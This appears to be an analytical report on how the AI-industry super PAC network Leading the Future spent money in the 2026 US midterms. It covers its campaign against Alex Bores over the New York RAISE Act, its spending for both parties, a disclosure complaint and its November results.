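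Vlasto responded by accusing Bores of hypocrisy and demanding that he disclose his products, clients and pay at Palantir. He also returned to AI, saying that Bores wanted to hand oversight to "Albany bureaucrats to appease his ideologically motivated doomer supporters." The charge of hypocrisy was awkward for the network because one of its donors, Joe Lonsdale, had co-founded Palantir. Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, not Think Big. This was a weak defense, because the two committees belonged to the same network and had the same leaders.

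Most of the spending came later. Think Big had spent $1.22 million on the race in 2026 by mid-February, according to a report to the FEC (2026) that Vlasto signed. He reported a figure of $6.55 million by June 11 in another filing with the FEC (2026). The final total was $8.16 million, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). This was less than the network had pledged, but it was 43% of what Think Big had reported spending for or against candidates by December 2026. The next largest sum, $1.43 million, supported Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois.

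Bores lost the June 23 primary to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, who won 39% of the vote. Bores came second, ahead of Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy. In a concession statement quoted by WYSU (2026), Bores said "AI oligarchs" had tried to make an example of the race and had failed.

The network campaigned against Bores, but Lasher, who defeated him, also supported AI regulation. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, quotes him telling "the two big AI companies" in his victory speech that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

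### The money for Bores and the claim of a backlash

Public First's Democratic super PAC entered the race in February with $450,000 for Bores, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Later reports of Public First's spending seem to conflict. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* put it at $10 million on the day of the primary, Rogelberg reported $19 million in support of Bores, and CNBC reported $20 million.

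CNBC's $20 million is Public First's spending on all 11 of its races, while Rogelberg's $19 million is for Bores alone but includes other super PACs. For example, in early June Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* showed $5.5 million in support of Bores. Public First's committee spent $3.01 million of that, You Can Push Back, a super PAC launched by the crypto investor Chris Larsen, spent $1.9 million, and Dream NYC spent the rest.

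Even with the other groups included, $19 million looks too high. Shortly before the vote, Michigan Public reported that spending for and against Bores totaled more than $15 million. An unsigned tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), lists $18.9 million both as Public First's total for all races and as the most spent on any one candidate. The $19 million figure may therefore be a national total mistakenly attributed to one race. The New Republic's figure of $10 million fits the other figures best. If that figure is right, Public First alone spent more to help Bores than Leading the Future spent to attack him.

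Critics of the network say it made Bores a serious candidate. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the network got involved. Calvin said the backlash "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat."

Bores became much better known, but the polls don't show that the attacks alone were responsible. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* compared three polls in March, after Think Big had spent nearly $2 million. Public First's poll had Bores in first place with 20%, while Leading the Future's poll and one for George Conway, another candidate, had him at 11%. All three sponsors had an interest in the results, but Conway had less reason than the two AI groups to understate Bores's support. If 11% was about right, most of his rise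 came after March, when his supporters were also spending millions. Some of them were responding to the network's attacks, so the backlash may have helped him by attracting donors as well as voters.

The result is also poor evidence that the attacks worked. Lasher was already the heavy favorite in prediction markets in March, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to support him. When Axios asked Vlasto about Bores's defeat, he said only that the network would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails." Calvin took the lack of celebration as a sign that the network knew it had not caused the defeat. But the network had another good reason not to celebrate, because the winner had co-sponsored the same law.

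The network may have cared more about deterring other politicians than about this seat. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the network was warning that anyone who led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input would become a target. Public First was assuring such politicians that they could count on its help. Lasher's experience suggests that a politician can support the same bill without becoming a target of the industry's spending if someone else leads the effort.

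### Supporting the RAISE Act and opposing its sponsor

In July 2026, two weeks after the primary, Vlasto told CNBC that Leading the Future did not oppose state laws. He gave the RAISE Act as an example of one the network supported. CNBC reported that the network had opposed Bores largely because he wanted a more aggressive version of the act than the one that became law.

In December 2025, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, sent legislators a draft with the bill's original text crossed out and replaced by a near copy of SB 53, as Axios reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Legislators negotiated some stricter provisions back in. Hochul signed the bill on December 19 on the condition that they adopt the agreed changes the following year, and she signed those changes on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California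 Makeover* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The main differences below come from the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison and City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

| | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act as amended | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the most duties | Those spending over $100 million a year on computing | Developers of the most powerful models with revenue over $500 million | Same as the amended RAISE Act |
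| Dangerous models | Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban; companies publish safety plans and risk assessments | No ban; similar publication duties |
| Time to report a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |

The most important change was probably the loss of the ban on releasing models that were too dangerous. The amended law mainly requires developers to explain how they handle the risks and report what goes wrong. Because of the revenue threshold, companies that spend a lot on computing but do not yet earn much are also exempt from the heaviest duties. Bores still counted the deal as a victory, because the final law was stricter than California's SB 53 and showed that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety."

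Given these changes, someone could reasonably oppose the first version and support the second. The amended law addresses the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, since New York's rules now largely match California's. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the signing for this reason. The amended law also removes the provision most likely to delay the release of a new model. Vlasto could support it until Congress passed a federal law, even one that replaced it.

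However, the changes do not fully explain the campaign against Bores. Hochul and the legislators had agreed on them by December 19, before the Palantir ad and most of the network's spending. In January, Vlasto was still attacking Bores for wanting to give oversight of AI to "Albany bureaucrats," although the law Hochul had just signed created an AI oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. By July, Vlasto supported that law. The network would also have had a reason to oppose Lasher if backing the stronger bill had been enough to make someone a target.

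The best explanation is that the network was worried about what Bores would do in Congress. In February he published a plan for federal AI legislation that included independent safety testing of powerful models and a tax on large AI companies to fund payments he called an "AI dividend," according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). Bores also wanted national rules for AI. Vlasto's positions are consistent if the network objected to strict regulation at any level of government, but the objection in its first ad was to states making their own rules.

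Brad Carson, the Democratic leader of Public First, is also open to preemption, though his organization has fought attempts to override state AI laws. He told CNBC that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington first dealt with AI's problems comprehensively. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, by contrast, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do." Vlasto's statements fall somewhere between the two. He promised strong guardrails but did not say how strong they would have to be before the network would support a law that replaced New York's.

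## Spending for both parties and the results of November 2026

*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found that Leading the Future's main super PAC had paid out about $52 million by the end of October 2026. It gave $20 million of that to Think Big, its committee for Democratic races, and $20 million to American Mission, its committee for Republican ones. The two parties did not get equal help, however, because Think Big spent $8.16 million attacking one Democrat, Alex Bores.

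### Who got the primary money

Leaving out the Bores campaign, Republicans got somewhat more than Democrats. The network spent at least $7.5 million supporting Republicans and $6.0 million supporting Democrats, so Democrats got about 44% of the support. These totals combine filings up to June 22, logged by candidate in the unsigned tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, with two figures from other sources. Transformer reported $1.43 million for Jesse Jackson Jr., and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reported $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, a House candidate in North Carolina. The true totals are higher, since the tracker omits some early spending, including most of the money for Melissa Bean in Illinois.

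The network backed different kinds of candidates in the two parties:

| Candidates | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| House members seeking reelection | $3.4 million (Torres, Menendez, Panetta, Morelle, Hoyle, Clarke) | $0.3 million (Obernolte) |
| House members running for the Senate | None | $1.7 million (Barr, Letlow, Moore, Hern) |
| Former House members | $2.6 million, plus Bean (Jackson, McAdams) | None |
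| Candidates new to Congress | None | $5.5 million (Kingston, Flint, Gober, Fuller, Sell, McKinney, Buckhout, Alme, Gaines, Yarbrough) |

Think Big mostly helped established Democrats keep their seats or return to the House. Every Democrat in the table had already served there, as had four others whom the network endorsed in April: Josh Gottheimer, Sam Liccardo, Suhas Subramanyam and Jimmy Gomez. Think Big later made an exception, spending more than $700,000 on Dan Koh, a newcomer running for a Massachusetts House seat. Most of the Republican money went to people trying to enter Congress for the first time, so American Mission was helping to choose new Republican members.

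The money spent on Democrats therefore changed Congress less than the totals suggest. A sitting member who wins a primary in a safe seat votes much as before, though perhaps with more goodwill toward the industry. But the support was more than token. Ritchie Torres of New York got over $1 million, a lot for a House primary and more than any Republican in the table received.

Spending outside congressional races leaned further toward Republicans. In May, the network endorsed 16 state legislators in eight states, all Republicans. It planned to promote them through issue ads from its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, so the sums do not appear in the super PACs' reports. The $5 million pledge in Florida was also for a Republican, Byron Donalds. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that by mid-March American Mission was the largest AI-related spender in Texas, where the network had supported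 only Republicans.

Across the industry, however, AI super PACs had spent more to benefit Democrats ($50.2 million) than Republicans ($28.8 million) by election day, according to White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026). But the Democratic total includes Public First's heavy spending for Bores, and it also appears to count attacks on Bores as help for Democrats, because another Democrat benefited.

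### Different ads for each party

Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns for and against midterm candidates. In ads that did not mention AI, Think Big told Utah voters they could trust Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA," while American Mission called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" in Texas.

The Nation (2026) found the same pattern across crypto, AI and AIPAC-linked groups. In their ads, the groups promised Democratic voters a candidate who would stand up to Trump, while the AI super PACs told Republican voters about Trump's endorsement. This approach makes sense because primary voters care much more about Trump than about federal AI law, and few people in Utah will see an ad aimed at Texas.

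Public First also ran contrasting ads in Texas, where its Republican committee supported Carlos De La Cruz and its Democratic committee supported Colin Allred. As with the Think Big and American Mission ads, the message about Trump depended on the audience, and neither ad mentioned AI. So contrasting ads are a feature of networks that back both parties in general, including Public First's, which supports stricter AI rules.

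Vlasto called in May for rising above politics, but Leading the Future was helping its candidates win by telling voters that these candidates would be reliable partisans. This need not prevent a deal, because legislators often campaign as partisans and then compromise on subjects their voters do not follow closely. A deal would be harder if voters began to follow AI closely.

The network's support sometimes looked like a standard package. Think Big began its spending on Rob Menendez in New Jersey and Jimmy Panetta in California with digital ad purchases of $556,000 each.

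### The complaint about Delaware companies

Super PACs must tell the Federal Election Commission (FEC) whom they pay. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed a complaint accusing Think Big and American Mission of hiding the real recipients of their payments. More than 90% of the two committees' spending had gone through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence, according to Bloomberg's report on the complaint (Birnbaum, 2026).

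By late October, American Mission had paid Summit Ridge Media Group $17.4 million and Think Big had paid Lantern Production Consultants $21.3 million, according to an Intercept investigation summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The payments covered a wide range of work, including ad production, media placement and consulting. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center, told The Intercept that this range suggested other firms were doing the work and might not want their names in public filings.

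The arrangement is not necessarily improper, since campaigns often pay an agency that then hires other firms. The dispute is about whether Summit Ridge and Lantern do real work or mainly pass money along. Public First's committees reported payments to known political firms, such as Bryson Gillette and SRCP Media, which makes the same question easier to judge in their case. Leading the Future's filings do not show which consultants work for it, or whether firms connected to Moffatt or Vlasto are among them.

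Leading the Future told Wired that its tactics were legal, but it did not respond to The Intercept. The FEC could not rule on the complaint in October because it had too few commissioners for a quorum. The complaint is against the two committees. Vlasto signed some of Think Big's spending reports, but that alone does not show who chose the payment arrangement.

The Campaign Legal Center's report *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) also calls more broadly for ending the legal framework that lets corporations and billionaires spend without limit on elections. It says AI donors support candidates who will champion their cause "regardless of political affiliation." The network describes itself in similar terms, but the Campaign Legal Center means this as a criticism.

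### Twenty-five wins by July

By early July, the network had backed 28 candidates, and 25 of them had won their primaries, CNBC reported. Two had not yet faced voters, and only Jackson had lost. In the spring, Moffatt told Fox News that "recent success across other primaries" had allowed the network to expand.

Many of these wins would probably have happened anyway. Val Hoyle, a Democratic incumbent in Oregon, won her primary with 78% of the vote after Think Big spent $292,000 on her. Andy Barr beat his main rival in Kentucky's Republican Senate primary by 64% to 28%. In Oklahoma's Senate race, American Mission backed Kevin Hern, a strong favorite, with $221,000, and Public First backed him with $808,000. A win for Hern would improve both networks' records, even though they disagree about AI regulation.

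Still, outside money has the best chance of making a difference in primaries. Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026) explains that the parties' main super PACs save most of their money for the general election, which leaves House primaries open to other groups. The network's money may well have helped newcomers in crowded Republican fields, such as Jim Kingston, who won outright in Georgia after American Mission spent $960,000. The count of 25 wins does not distinguish such cases from Hoyle's.

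### The cautious autumn

In July the network's main super PAC had $31.5 million left after paying its party committees, and Axios wrote that the industry's biggest spending might still be ahead.

The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) reported that Leading the Future and Public First had spent $50.7 million on the primaries but only $8.5 million on the general election by late October. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated that just 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

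Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26. About $2.3 million of that (31%) went to competitive races, all of it in support of Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. The network still had $34 million in cash as of its latest report. Public First had spent nothing on the general election until a few days before October 26.

Sledge's explanation is that the networks had realized how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated how much people hated the building of data centers. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants tougher AI regulation, paid for the poll, and people often overstate how much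 one fact would change their vote. But the result helps explain why a candidate in a close race might not want the network's help, even if its ads never mentioned AI. Dayen (2026) reported in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* that by early October the industry's biggest donors were holding back for this reason.

Because the network supports both parties, it had another reason to stay out of contested general election races. Spending in one means helping one party against the other, and the White House had already complained about the network's support for Democrats. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Fairshake also supports both parties and spent tens of millions of dollars on contested races in the same election.

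### The results in November

Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." The morning after the election, White put the AI money behind Graham at nearly $4.1 million, including spending on her primary runoff. A day later, Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported $4.8 million from two super PACs linked to Leading the Future. Late filings may account for the difference. By either figure, the network spent more on Graham's race than on any other except the one against Bores.

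The network spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Those seats should be counted separately because, as White found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), crypto and AI super PACs won all of the races they were sure to win, while most of their money in competitive races backed losers. White classed a general election as competitive if the Cook Political Report, which rates races, called it a toss-up or only leaning to one party, and she used close polling to identify competitive primaries. The two industries' super PACs spent in 171 contests, 105 of which were never in serious doubt.

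Fairshake's high win rate came largely from backing favorites. It claimed victories in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. By White's count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

White's totals for competitive races are a poor guide to Leading the Future, however. The two industries' side lost nine of the first 12 competitive races that were called, but $64 million of the losing money was crypto spending against Sherrod Brown in Ohio. Several of the other defeats involved crypto groups or separate AI groups. Among the races in which Leading the Future spent money, these were the main ones with a real contest at some stage:

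| Race | The network's spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District | $8.16 million against Bores | Bores lost the primary to another sponsor of the RAISE Act |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Graham | Lost the general election |
| Illinois 2nd District | $1.43 million for Jackson | Lost the primary |
| Montana 1st District | At least $877,000 for Aaron Flint | Won the primary; the general election was too close to call on November 4 |
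| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Buckhout's primary | Won the primary, lost the general election |

This is a weak record for the money spent, though five races are too few to say much about the network's skill at choosing or helping candidates. Buckhout's case shows that a primary win can be worth little in a competitive district. Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her in the general election, more than Leading the Future had spent to get her nominated, and the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis, kept the seat.

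It is unclear how much AI contributed to Graham's defeat. Democrats won control of Congress, as Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, and took Republican Senate seats in states including Texas, Iowa and Kansas, so a Republican senator could have lost without AI companies' involvement. But voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan, so Andrews's nickname for Graham drew on an issue voters cared about. The network's money could have hurt Graham by making the nickname more believable, or it could have helped, but not enough to win the race.

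Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," but its own results were mixed. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost. It also spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he lost in November. Most Republicans backed by either AI network lost in the closest races, according to a Fortune tally relayed by Stan. Supporting stronger safeguards did not protect them, which suggests that party mattered more than AI policy in those races.

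In October, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. His remark applied to both sides, but it was awkward for Leading the Future because Greg Brockman was among its largest donors. That month a spokesperson for Public First, a rival, claimed that Leading the Future was "going dark" and that its biggest backers were leaving. But the network finished the election with just over $20 million, which it can use in later campaigns.

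The safe-seat wins may still be useful in the new Congress. Sledge suggested that the aim might be to gain a few allies there, since blocking regulation can be as valuable as passing laws. That works for an industry that wants Congress to leave it alone, but Leading the Future also wants Congress to replace state AI laws, which blocking bills would leave in force. To pass a national framework, it would need a majority that includes the Democratic leaders who now control what comes to a vote.
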